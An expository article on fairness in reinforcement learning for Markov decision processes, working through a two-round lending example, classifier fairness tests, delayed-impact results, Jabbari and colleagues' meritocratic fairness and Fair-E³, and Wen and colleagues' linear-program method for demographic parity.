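# Fair reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes and the rewards of actions never taken

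## Sequential decisions, fairness tests and two meanings of "counterfactual"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, mostly by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. Fair reinforcement learning adds requirements on how those actions affect people, such as loan applicants, defendants or patients. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions in which each can change the circumstances of the next. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to 2017 and note that most research on fairness in machine learning still deals with one-shot classification, where a program makes a single prediction about each person.

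Much of the argument within the field is about the outcomes of actions not taken. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it or how it would have affected the applicant. Fairness definitions differ in how much of this missing information they require.

### A lender's decisions as a Markov decision process

Suppose a lender decides twice about the same applicant. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, work through this case, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. An MDP has six parts, which here are:

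- **States** $S$: what the lender knows at the moment of deciding. A state records the applicant's type (prime or subprime), their group (minority or majority) and whether this is the first or second application, which makes eight states.
- **Actions** $A$: grant the loan or reject the application.
- **Transition probabilities** $T(s' \mid s,a)$: the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this case only the clock moves. Type and group stay as they were.
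- **Rewards** $R(s,a)$: what the lender gains on average from an action. A repaid loan brings 3, a default 0 and a rejection 2.
- **A discount factor** $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.
- **A starting distribution** $\mu$: minority applicants are twice as likely to be subprime as prime, and majority applicants the reverse.

Prime applicants repay a first loan with probability 70% and a second with probability 80%. For subprime applicants, the probabilities are 60% and 70%. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the applicant reached the current state.

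A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The lender's return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, and two functions describe the return that a policy leads one to expect. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for a lender who follows $\pi$ from there on. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and following $\pi$ afterwards. With a star for the values under the best possible policy, the two fit together in the Bellman equation:

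$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s'), \qquad V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} Q^{*}(s,a).$$

A lender who knows $Q^{*}$ needs nothing else to act optimally: in each state, take the action with the larger number.

As an illustration, we take $\gamma = 1$ and work backwards. A second loan to a prime applicant is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the lender, against 2 for a rejection, so the lender grants it. We then use this 2.4 to calculate the value of both first-round actions. Blandin and Kash give the applicant 2 for a loan repaid, −1 for a default and 0 for a rejection. The table shows $Q^{*}$ for the lender and the applicant's expected return if the lender takes the same action and then follows the policy that is best for the lender.

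| Applicant and round | Lender, if it grants | Lender, if it rejects | Applicant, if granted | Applicant, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime, second | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Subprime, second | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Prime, first | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Subprime, first | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The lender's best policy is to reject subprime applicants in the first round and lend in every other case. Each rejection saves the lender 0.2 and leaves the applicant 0.8 worse off. Group membership is not in the table because it affects neither repayment nor reward, yet the policy rejects two thirds of minority applicants and one third of majority applicants in the first round.

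The table also has an entry for the first loan to a subprime applicant, which a lender following the best policy never makes. $Q^{*}$ always has such entries because it assigns a value to every action in every state. A definition of fairness that uses $Q^{*}$ therefore already refers to the rewards of actions not taken, though only to the decision-maker's rewards.

In this example, a loan does not affect the borrower's later chances. In a modified illustration, a first loan raises a subprime applicant's second-round repayment probability from 70% to 80%, perhaps because the money pays for training. The first loan alone is still worth less than a rejection, at 1.8 against 2. But it now leads to a second loan worth 2.4, so its total value is 4.2 against 4.1 for a rejection, and the lender's best first-round decision changes from rejecting the applicant to lending. A method that scored each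 decision separately would miss this.

The lender's reward and the applicant's benefit need separate accounts. Blandin and Kash write the lender's side as a cost, the negative of its expected return, and the applicant's side as a benefit $W$ that a second reward function $w$ generates:

$$C_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad W_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t w(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

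Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, had made the same distinction earlier, calling the applicant's rewards "agent rewards". In their loan example, the agent reward is 1 whenever the bank offers a loan and 0 otherwise, so an applicant who borrows and defaults counts as well served. The framework allows other agent rewards, but someone has to choose one, and the result of any fairness test depends on that choice.

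### Demographic parity and equal opportunity for classifiers

The tests that researchers later carried over to MDPs come from classification. In Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, both appear side by side. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the decision (1 for accept), $Y$ the true outcome (1 for an applicant who repays) and $Z$ the protected attribute, here a group label of 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires

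$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1).$$

It compares acceptance rates among everyone who applies. Equal opportunity requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z,\, Y=1) \;\text{ to be the same for } z=0 \text{ and } z=1,$$

which compares acceptance rates among those who would repay. To illustrate, take 100 applicants from each group, and let 60 in one group and 30 in the other be people who would repay. A lender who accepts 45 from each group satisfies demographic parity, whoever the 45 happen to be. A lender who accepts 40 of the 60 repayers and 20 of the 30 satisfies equal opportunity, and it makes no difference how many future defaulters it accepts alongside them.

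Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity because they saw two flaws in demographic parity, both of which Dwork and colleagues had raised in 2012. A lender can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. And when repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, one that accepts exactly the people who will repay, whereas equal opportunity always permits it.

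Both tests are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. An auditor can therefore apply them to a secret credit score without seeing how the score works. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can differ in their causes, and in how well they can be defended as fair, yet produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart.

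The formulas are also incomplete for sequential decisions because they have no term for how acceptance or rejection affects the person afterwards. And they treat $Y$ as a settled fact about each applicant, although in practice a lender sees it only for the people it lent to.

### When a loan changes the borrower

How much this gap matters became clear in 2018. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what the two tests do to the credit scores of the group they are meant to help. Their model has a single step of feedback. A borrower with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment raises the score by $c_+$ and default lowers it, so the expected change from a loan is

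$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

with $c_-$ negative. The bank's expected profit has the same form, with its own gain $u_+$ and loss $u_-$. Averaging $\Delta(x)$ over everyone in a group, with zero for those whom the bank turns down, gives the change in the group's mean score. If that change is negative, Liu and colleagues speak of active harm.

They assume that the bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's. Any loan that is profitable on average then also raises the borrower's score on average, so a bank that only maximizes profit never causes active harm. A fairness constraint removes that protection. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, and the bank picks the most profitable share. When the disadvantaged group is small, that share is close to the most profitable one for the larger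 group. The bank may then lend to many people in the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, and their scores fall.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, assuming that a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. Under those assumptions, a loan is expected to raise a borrower's score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds and to lower it if the chance is below that. If a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. A profit-maximizing bank therefore turns away borrowers whose chance is between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would be expected to help them. At this four-to-one ratio, demographic parity led the bank to lend to Black borrowers with such low scores that the group's mean score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned,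 the bank broke even only at about 91% and lent more sparingly, and demographic parity caused no active harm.

Equal opportunity caused no active harm in either simulation, but this is not guaranteed in general. Liu and colleagues prove that either constraint can raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's mean score, depending on the score distributions and the size of the group. Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to that group than it would without any constraint. If the bank already underestimates the group's scores, the constraints do harm in a narrower range of cases.

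The main weakness of the model is that a rejection does not harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues defend this for credit scores, where a refused application does little damage compared with a default, and they show how to add a term for the harm. Wen and colleagues include it in their model. Their state is a pair of numbers $(\alpha, \beta)$ summarizing the evidence for and against the applicant's ability to repay. A repayment adds 1 to $\alpha$, a default adds 1 to $\beta$, and a rejection may add $\tau$ to $\beta$, so a rejection does as much damage as a default when $\tau = 1$. Their reasoning is that people without access to a bank turn to more expensive credit.

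Wen and colleagues then simulated repeated lending with a requirement that average outcomes for the two groups differ by no more than 0.10. Under demographic parity, a policy trained as if decisions had no effect on applicants missed the target, with a gap of 0.14, while one that took the effects into account met it at almost no cost to the bank. Under equal opportunity, the first policy's gap was 0.11, only slightly over the limit. They chose several of the parameters by hand, including $\tau$, so the results show that the problem can arise but are little guide to its size in real lending.

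A fairer policy can also turn out better for both sides once each policy has reshaped its own population, so the results above don't show that fairness constraints tend to backfire. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) finds that this happens under fairly mild conditions. The first is that fairness means keeping down the losses of whichever group is worse off, so that more weight on fairness never reduces anyone's acceptance rate. The second is that lending to a disadvantaged applicant right at the lender's break-even point reduces the lender's later costs from that person, on average, compared with a rejection. Under these conditions, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake even by the lender's own standards.

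This is compatible with the 2018 result, because the effect on borrowers depends on how far the constraint pushes lending below break-even. In the simulation with break-even at 80%, lending slightly below that point reaches people whose scores a loan should raise, while lending far below it reaches people whose scores a loan should lower. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the lender's gains are not necessarily good for borrowers. If the lender's losses include every wrong prediction, it can also gain from defaults, because a borrower whose score has collapsed is easy to classify correctly.

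### Another action, or another group

All of these results compare what happened to people with what would have happened under a different decision, which is one meaning of "counterfactual". The word has another meaning in the fairness literature, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve imagining that something had been different.

"Counterfactual" can refer to what would have happened to the same person if the lender had taken another action or followed another policy. It can also refer to what the lender would have decided, using the same rule, if the person had belonged to another group. Counterfactual fairness, the best-known requirement of the second kind, requires the decision to be the same for either group. Blandin and Kash explicitly separate the two meanings and place their own work with the question about other policies.

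The answers can differ, as they do for the subprime minority applicant in the two-round example, whom the lender rejects the first time. The lender considers only type, so it would also have rejected an otherwise identical majority applicant, and a test that varies only the group label detects no unfairness. (Whether the applicant would still have been subprime in another group is a harder question.) Yet a different policy would have given this applicant an expected benefit of 1.9 instead of 1.1.

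The two questions also require different knowledge. Working out what another loan decision would have brought requires a model of how decisions affect outcomes, while working out what would have followed from another group membership requires a model of how race or sex affects everything else in the applicant's file. Liu and colleagues consider the first less demanding because the mechanism is economic and more tangible, although they accept that it can still require considerable domain knowledge.

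Blandin and Kash object that a fairness definition for MDPs can judge a policy without fully taking into account what the same people, and the decision-maker, would have received under other policies. A policy may then pass the test while denying some people a good outcome that was available at an acceptable loss to the decision-maker.

Blandin and Kash write that one earlier definition, the version of equal opportunity from Wen and colleagues, does "not fully consider counterfactual scenarios". "Not fully" is accurate, because it does consider some. As Blandin and Kash render it, the definition sorts applicants by their probability of repaying a loan in the first round, and for anyone the lender rejects in that round, that probability concerns a loan that was never made. They object that the sorting stops at the first round. Their alternative, Utility Equal Opportunity, counts a person as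 qualified if some available policy would serve both that person and the decision-maker well enough. The criticism of Wen and colleagues appears in an appendix, in a comparison of two definitions on one small example, and extending it to any other definition would require a separate argument.

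## Fairness as never favouring a worse action

The first fairness definition for MDPs applies to a program that is still learning. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require that, with high probability, the learner never chooses one action more often than another unless the first has the higher $Q^{*}$, meaning that it brings the decision-maker a higher long-term return. (Reuel and Ma's later survey has the same title.)

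Jabbari and colleagues' main example is hiring. Each action is a choice about people, such as which applicants to target, and the reward is the effect on the firm's productivity. A firm that recruits only from familiar backgrounds may do well at first while learning nothing about anyone else. Jabbari and colleagues want every decision to be fair, not only the final policy, because the firm could otherwise badly mistreat people who apply during a long learning period.

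### The bandit version

The rule comes from a simpler setting, the bandit problem. A learner repeatedly picks one of $k$ options, called arms, and receives a random reward, and its choice has no effect on later rounds. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, treat each arm as a population. In every round the learner sees a description $x_j$ of one applicant from each population $j$ and chooses among them. An unknown function $f_j$ gives the expected reward from choosing that applicant. If $\pi_j$ is the probability of choosing applicant $j$, the learner is fair when, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and for every pair of applicants,

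$$\pi_j > \pi_{j'} \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j(x_j) > f_{j'}(x_{j'}).$$

Two equally good applicants must therefore have equal chances. This is usually called meritocratic fairness, where merit means expected reward. The learner must not favour one applicant over another who is at least as creditworthy, but acceptance rates can differ between populations, so a population that repays less often may receive fewer loans.

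A lender who wants the highest reward has no reason to prefer a worse applicant, and Joseph and colleagues show that this fairness rule doesn't reduce the lender's reward once it knows who is better. The rule does reduce reward while the lender is still learning, because it must treat applicants alike until the evidence is strong. Their algorithm puts a confidence interval around each arm's estimated reward, and plays an arm as often as the best-looking one as long as a chain of overlapping intervals connects the two. With $k$ arms, it needs on the order of $k^3$ rounds before its average loss starts to shrink, against $k$ rounds without the fairness rule, and no fair algorithm can do better. In some contextual problems the gap is exponential, for example when the reward depends on whether an applicant meets every condition on an unknown list.

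### Three versions of the rule for Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the immediate reward is a poor measure of an action's merit. In the modified lending example, a first loan to a subprime applicant is worth less to the lender than a rejection in that round, but it improves the applicant's later chances and is worth more over both rounds. A rule based on immediate reward would still forbid the lender to lend more often than it rejects. More generally, it would forbid favouring any action that gives up short-term reward for a larger return. Jabbari and colleagues therefore replace immediate reward with $Q^{*}$, which includes the later consequences.

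Let $\mathcal{L}(s,a,h)$ be the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ after the history $h$ of everything it has observed. Exact fairness requires, for every MDP, round, state and pair of actions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over histories,

$$Q^{*}(s,a) \ge Q^{*}(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h).$$

The two relaxations each add a tolerance $\alpha$, in different places. Approximate-choice fairness lets the learner favour a worse action slightly:

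$$Q^{*}(s,a) \ge Q^{*}(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h) - \alpha.$$

Approximate-action fairness lets it favour a slightly worse action, by as much as it likes:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) > Q^{*}(s,a') + \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h).$$

As an illustration, the table applies all three to the first-round decisions in the original lending example, with $\alpha = 0.15$.

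| Applicant | $Q^{*}$ of lending and rejecting | Exact: chance of a loan | Approximate-choice | Approximate-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 4.5 and 4.4 | at least 50% | at least 42.5% | any |
| Subprime | 3.9 and 4.1 | at most 50% | at most 57.5% | at most 50% |

A lender who decides every application by coin toss satisfies all three versions of fairness. So does one who always takes the best action, although exact fairness also requires choosing evenly among actions that tie for best. The difficulty is in moving from random choices to the best action while staying fair.

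### A chain of states that takes a million steps

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of $n$ states to prove how slow this can be. In each state the learner can go right, to the next state, or left, back to the start. Going right in the last state means staying there. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner has to get there to find out which.

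If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, all actions are equally good everywhere, and exact fairness requires the learner to choose each with equal probability. If it gives a reward of 1, going right is always better, so always going right is fair. The learner can't tell the two cases apart until it reaches the last state, so to be sure of being fair in the first case, it has to choose at random in the second case too.

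To reach the last of 20 states, the learner must go right 19 times in a row, and going left once returns it to the start. This takes 1,048,574 steps on average, while a learner free to keep going right needs 19. With three actions, two of which lead back to the start, the average is about 1.7 billion. In general, the number of steps is on the order of $k^n$ for $k$ actions and $n$ states, whereas it grows only polynomially with $n$ for standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

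The formal theorem applies to much longer chains, with at least 2,500 states. It measures performance by the best return available from the states the learner visits, and in a short chain even the first state can be close enough to the end to score well. The chain is also a worst case, because one wrong step undoes all progress. In the two-round example, a lender that decides by coin toss grants both loans to a quarter of applicants, so it would learn the values of its actions fairly quickly.

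Approximate-choice fairness hardly helps, because the lower bound becomes $(k/(1+k\alpha))^n$, which is still exponential in the number of states. In the 20-state chain with two actions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner may go right 55% of the time, which reduces the average wait from about a million steps to about 190,000.

For approximate-action fairness, Jabbari and colleagues give a bound on the order of $(k^{1/(1-\gamma)})^c$ steps, where $c$ is a constant between ½ and 1. This bound no longer depends on the number of states, but it does depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. With two actions ($k = 2$), $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

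Their proof of this last bound reuses the chain and seems to have a gap there. Approximate-action fairness allows any mixture of two equally good actions, so a learner that has found out where both actions lead can keep going right, whatever the reward in the last state. A small change to the example appears to repair the argument. Every state between the first and the last now gives a reward a little over $\alpha$ lower than the first state does, and so does the last state in the bad case. Going right is then worse than going left by more than $\alpha$ in the bad case and, if the chain isn't too long, better by more than $\alpha$ in the good case. The learner again has to choose at random until it knows which case it is in.

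### Fair-E³

Approximate-action fairness is the version that Jabbari and colleagues recommend, and Fair-E³ is their algorithm for it. They adapted it from E³, an algorithm that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It works as follows:

1. The learner treats a state as known once it has started enough random trajectories there. A random trajectory is a run of $H$ steps in which every action is equally likely, where $H$ is the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The trajectories must be numerous enough to estimate the state's reward, its transition probabilities and the $Q^{*}$ of each action.
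2. In an unknown state, the learner sets off on another random trajectory. This is always fair, because it favours no action.
3. In a known state, it uses its estimates to build two simplified MDPs. Both merge all the unknown states into one state that the learner cannot leave. In the exploitation MDP, the known states keep their rewards and the merged state pays nothing. In the exploration MDP, only the merged state pays.
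4. From both, it deletes every action whose estimated $Q^{*}$ is more than $\alpha$ below that of the best action in the same state. The result is called a restricted MDP.
5. It finds the best policy in each restricted MDP and simulates the exploration policy to estimate its chance of reaching an unknown state. If the chance is high enough, the learner explores. Otherwise it exploits what it knows. Whenever it enters an unknown state, it returns to step 2.

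Step 4 keeps the planned moves fair. Without it, the quickest path to an unknown state might use actions that the learner already knows to be much worse than the alternatives. Every policy in a restricted MDP is approximate-action fair, and the restriction does not reduce performance because it keeps all the best actions. In the lending example with $\alpha = 0.15$, a lender that already knew the values could explore using both actions on prime applicants. For first-time subprime applicants, it would remove the loan action and always reject.

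Jabbari and colleagues also prove that the learner can still make progress when its actions are restricted. From any known state, either some exploitation policy earns nearly as much as the best policy, or some exploration policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state.

The expensive part is the random trajectories. Ordinary E³ only has to learn what each action does next, but Fair-E³ has to know how good each action is in the long run before it may favour one. A random trajectory gives direct evidence about a particular policy only if it happens to follow that policy's choices, which for a policy without randomness has probability $1/k^H$. This is where the exponential dependence on the horizon comes from. The bound that Jabbari and colleagues state for the number of steps until the learner is nearly optimal is

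$$\tilde{O}\!\left(k^{5+1/(1-\gamma)} \cdot \frac{T^{*}_{\epsilon}\, n^{5}}{(1-\gamma)^{12}\,\epsilon^{2}\,\min(\alpha,\epsilon)^{4}}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in performance, and $T^{*}_{\epsilon}$ is the mixing time, the number of steps the best policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern of states. The formula omits logarithmic factors, one of which belongs in the exponent of $k$. With that factor included, $H$ is about 44 rather than 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

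The bound is a theoretical achievement because it is polynomial in the number of states, but it is far too large to be practical. For 20 states and two actions, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1, the printed formula gives about $10^{29}$ steps before multiplying by the mixing time. The exactly fair learner reaches the end of the 20-state chain in a million steps. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimize the bound, and an upper bound can be far above what an algorithm needs in practice. Still, Fair-E³ is guaranteed to beat plain coin-tossing only on large problems.

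They started from E³ mainly because it is simple. Faster, more recent algorithms would also be harder to adapt, because they tend to rely on optimism, treating an action as good until there is evidence otherwise. Optimism often violates this kind of fairness, because the learner favours an uncertain action before it has evidence that the action is better. An awkward consequence of the fairness rule is that a firm that knows little about applicants from some background is not allowed to favour them in order to learn more, even if the extra hiring would benefit them and later prove profitable.

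### Later work

Within months, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) strengthened the results for bandits in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*. They improved the guarantees for linear rewards while assuming less about the number and structure of the choices, and extended the analysis to infinitely many choices. They proved that the loss due to fairness in the infinite case unavoidably depends on the particular problem. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two later variants, one from 2018 that works without knowing anyone's group and a group version from 2022. The original idea is still in use in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026), which defines merit as an arm's expected reward in the given context.

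Fewer papers have built on the MDP results. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the running-time bound for Fair-E³ largely unchanged from 2017. Jabbari and colleagues had asked whether any meaningful fairness notion would allow learning in time polynomial in every parameter, including $1/(1-\gamma)$. Most later researchers instead changed the definition of fairness to constrain what whole groups receive. Wen and colleagues gave as one reason that the optimal policy is always fair under the 2017 rule (with ties split evenly, in the exact version), so a decision-maker that already knows the dynamics has no separate fairness problem to solve.

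Jabbari has since done the same. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) describes the 2017 paper as having shown that meritocratic fairness is incompatible with maximizing utility. More precisely, the conflict is with learning to maximize utility quickly. Jabbari and Wang's new definition limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the lender has made its decisions. They measure the price of fairness as the share of its best possible profit that the lender gives up in the worst case.

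In a single round, that share can be close to 100%, even when the two groups' scores have almost the same distribution. Over many rounds it can be low if the lender first makes loans that lose money but are expected to raise borrowers' scores. The lender in this model knows each borrower's chance of repayment from the start, so the result doesn't shorten the wait in the 2017 chain. But it allows a kind of investment in people that the older rule never requires when the investment isn't profitable for the lender.

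### Favouring one group without breaking the rule

Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires little. A learner must never favour the worse option, but it doesn't have to favour the better one. It can therefore choose group A whenever A's candidate is better and toss a coin whenever B's candidate is better, which they call a type of "conditional discrimination". If each group has the better candidate half the time, group A gets 75% of the places and group B 25%, even though the groups are equally good and every decision was fair by the exact definition.

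The lending example has another form of the same problem. Its MDP considers one applicant at a time, and the rule only compares actions within a state. A lender could approve every prime majority applicant but only half of the prime minority applicants, even though the two groups are equally likely to repay. This lender would satisfy the rule, because in each state it lends at least as often as it rejects. The rule compares two people only if the designer makes choosing each of them an action in the same state, as in the hiring example.

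Jabbari and colleagues present the definition as a necessary but not sufficient condition for fairness. This strengthens their negative results, because learning under any stricter requirement that includes this one must be at least as slow. It also weakens their positive result, because Fair-E³ has a guarantee against favouring much worse actions but none against conditional discrimination.

### The value of an untaken action, and to whom

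Blandin and Kash list the 2017 paper among attempts to extend fairness to sequential decisions and do not criticize its definition. They object generally that existing definitions don't fully account for what other actions would have led to. The formulas have to be checked to see whether this objection applies to the 2017 definition.

Read literally, the fairness rule depends on the $Q^{*}$ values of all actions, including those the learner will never take again. The lower bounds are in effect the minimum number of steps needed to learn these values. Fair-E³ learns them by trying every action many times. This avoids having to estimate them from records of past decisions, but it only works for a decision-maker that can experiment on applicants.

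But all these values are returns to the decision-maker. In the original lending example, the lender's best policy rejects all first-time subprime applicants and satisfies all three versions of the rule. The definition includes the 0.2 that each rejection saves the lender but not the 0.8 that the applicant loses, and no value of $\alpha$ makes the rejection unfair.

Replacing the lender's values with the applicant's would create another problem. In this example every applicant does better with a loan in both rounds, so the lender would have to lend to each of them at least half the time, whatever it cost. A definition that includes both the lender's and the applicant's values needs some way to weigh them against each other, and the 2017 rule uses only one set of values.

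$Q^{*}$ also assumes that, after each action, the decision-maker will do whatever is best for itself. The comparison therefore leaves out any policy that would serve the applicant well over several rounds at a small loss to the lender in each. The objection does hold here, because the definition includes every other action but not every other policy.

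## Equal average outcomes for groups

The 2017 rule ignores what applicants receive, so a lender can follow it while one group does far worse than another. Wen and colleagues instead have the lender maximize its own return using only policies under which the two groups of applicants do about equally well on average. They first posted this work in 2019 and published a revised version in 2021 as *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*.

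### Demographic parity in a Markov decision process

Each state now records the applicant's group $z$ along with everything else the lender knows. The lender has a reward function $R$ and the applicant has a benefit function $w$, as before. Under a policy $\pi$, the expected benefit of an applicant who starts in group $z$ is

$$\bar W_z(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t w(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 \text{ in group } z\Big].$$

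The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted total into a weighted average over time, so a benefit of 1 in every round gives exactly 1. A policy satisfies demographic parity with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

$$\big|\bar W_{\text{maj}}(\pi) - \bar W_{\text{min}}(\pi)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

If $w$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and decisions never change anyone's state, requiring equal average outcomes is the same as the ordinary classifier test of whether groups have equal approval rates. Wen and colleagues' version of equal opportunity makes the same comparison of average outcomes, but only among qualified applicants.

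Because the definition averages over time, large gaps between groups can cancel out. Suppose a lender approves only majority applicants in odd-numbered rounds and only minority applicants in even-numbered ones. With little discounting, the two averages are almost equal, although one group gets all the loans in every round. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) rules this out by requiring parity at each time step. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also detects such gaps, using a measure that takes the absolute difference in action rates at each step before averaging. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) still compares long-run totals, defining demographic parity as similar returns for different groups.

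### A loan model in which refusals do damage

In Wen and colleagues' loan example, the pair $(\alpha,\beta)$ that summarizes an applicant's record defines a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the bank's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. A refusal adds $\tau$ to $\beta$, which lowers the estimate.

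A refusal lowers the bank's estimate more when the applicant's record is short. For example, the bank's estimate is 80% both for an applicant with the record (8, 2) and for one with (4, 1). With $\tau = 1$, one refusal lowers the first applicant's estimate to 73% and the second's to 67%. Wen and colleagues give minority applicants shorter records at the start, because lenders often have less data about them. They also make the bank risk-averse by subtracting a penalty for uncertain profits from its reward. They are concerned that a cautious bank refuses people it knows little about and so never learns more about them.

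In Wen and colleagues' simulation, the bank's most profitable policy ignored race and earned 10.43, but it left a gap of 0.42 between the groups' outcomes, when the target was 0.10. A policy trained to meet the target earned 10.40. They also tried a policy that stays fair however the population changes, which in this model means treating every applicant alike, whatever their record. It closed the gap but earned only 10.00. They ran these tests with a sampling-based search because their exact method needs a finite number of states.

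### The linear program

The exact method starts with a change of variables. Searching directly for the best fair policy is difficult because it involves multiplying probabilities that depend on decisions in different rounds. For example, the chance of a second-round loan to an applicant with a damaged record is the chance that such an applicant exists, which depends on first-round decisions, times the chance that the lender approves them. Averaging the action probabilities of two fair policies can therefore give an unfair one.

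The new variables are the entries of the occupancy measure. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) describes it as the expected discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action, multiplied by $1-\gamma$:

$$\lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These numbers add up to 1. Any average over time is now a weighted sum, whether of the lender's reward or of the applicants' benefit. Finding the best fair policy becomes a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

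$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

subject to, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a} \lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a),$$

and

$$\Big|\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{maj}}} \sum_{s \in \text{maj}}\sum_{a} \lambda(s,a)\,w(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{min}}} \sum_{s \in \text{min}}\sum_{a} \lambda(s,a)\,w(s,a) \;\Big| \le \epsilon.$$

The first set of constraints balances the flow of applicants. The left side is how often applicants are in state $s'$, and the right side adds up those who start there and those who arrive from other states. Without these constraints, the program could place applicants in the most profitable states even if they had no way of getting there. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the constraints are the occupancy measure of some policy.

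The last line is the demographic parity constraint. $p_z$ is the share of applicants who start in group $z$, and dividing by it turns a group's contribution to the total into an average per member. The absolute value can be written as two linear inequalities, one for each direction of the gap.

Once the computer has found the best $\lambda$, the policy follows by division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \lambda(s,a')}.$$

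*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that any action can be chosen in a state where the denominator is zero, because the policy never reaches that state.

Most of this program is standard in the theory of constrained MDPs, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 textbook. Wen and colleagues' contribution is to show that the parity requirement is linear in $\lambda$. They prove that, whenever a fair policy exists, the program returns the best one in time polynomial in the problem's size.

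### Why nobody may change group

The parity constraint is linear only because group membership is permanent. Each $\lambda(s,a)$ adds together all visits to a state, regardless of which group people started in. If nobody changes group, everyone in a majority state started in the majority, so the sum over majority states is the majority's benefit.

Suppose instead that the two groups are people under and over 40. Visits to the over-40 states then include some by people who were under 40 when they first applied, and $\lambda$ does not record how many. Wen and colleagues therefore restrict the exact method to what they call separable MDPs, where the protected attribute stays fixed. They consider this reasonable for attributes such as race and gender, and doubt that the fairness requirement makes sense for an attribute that can change.

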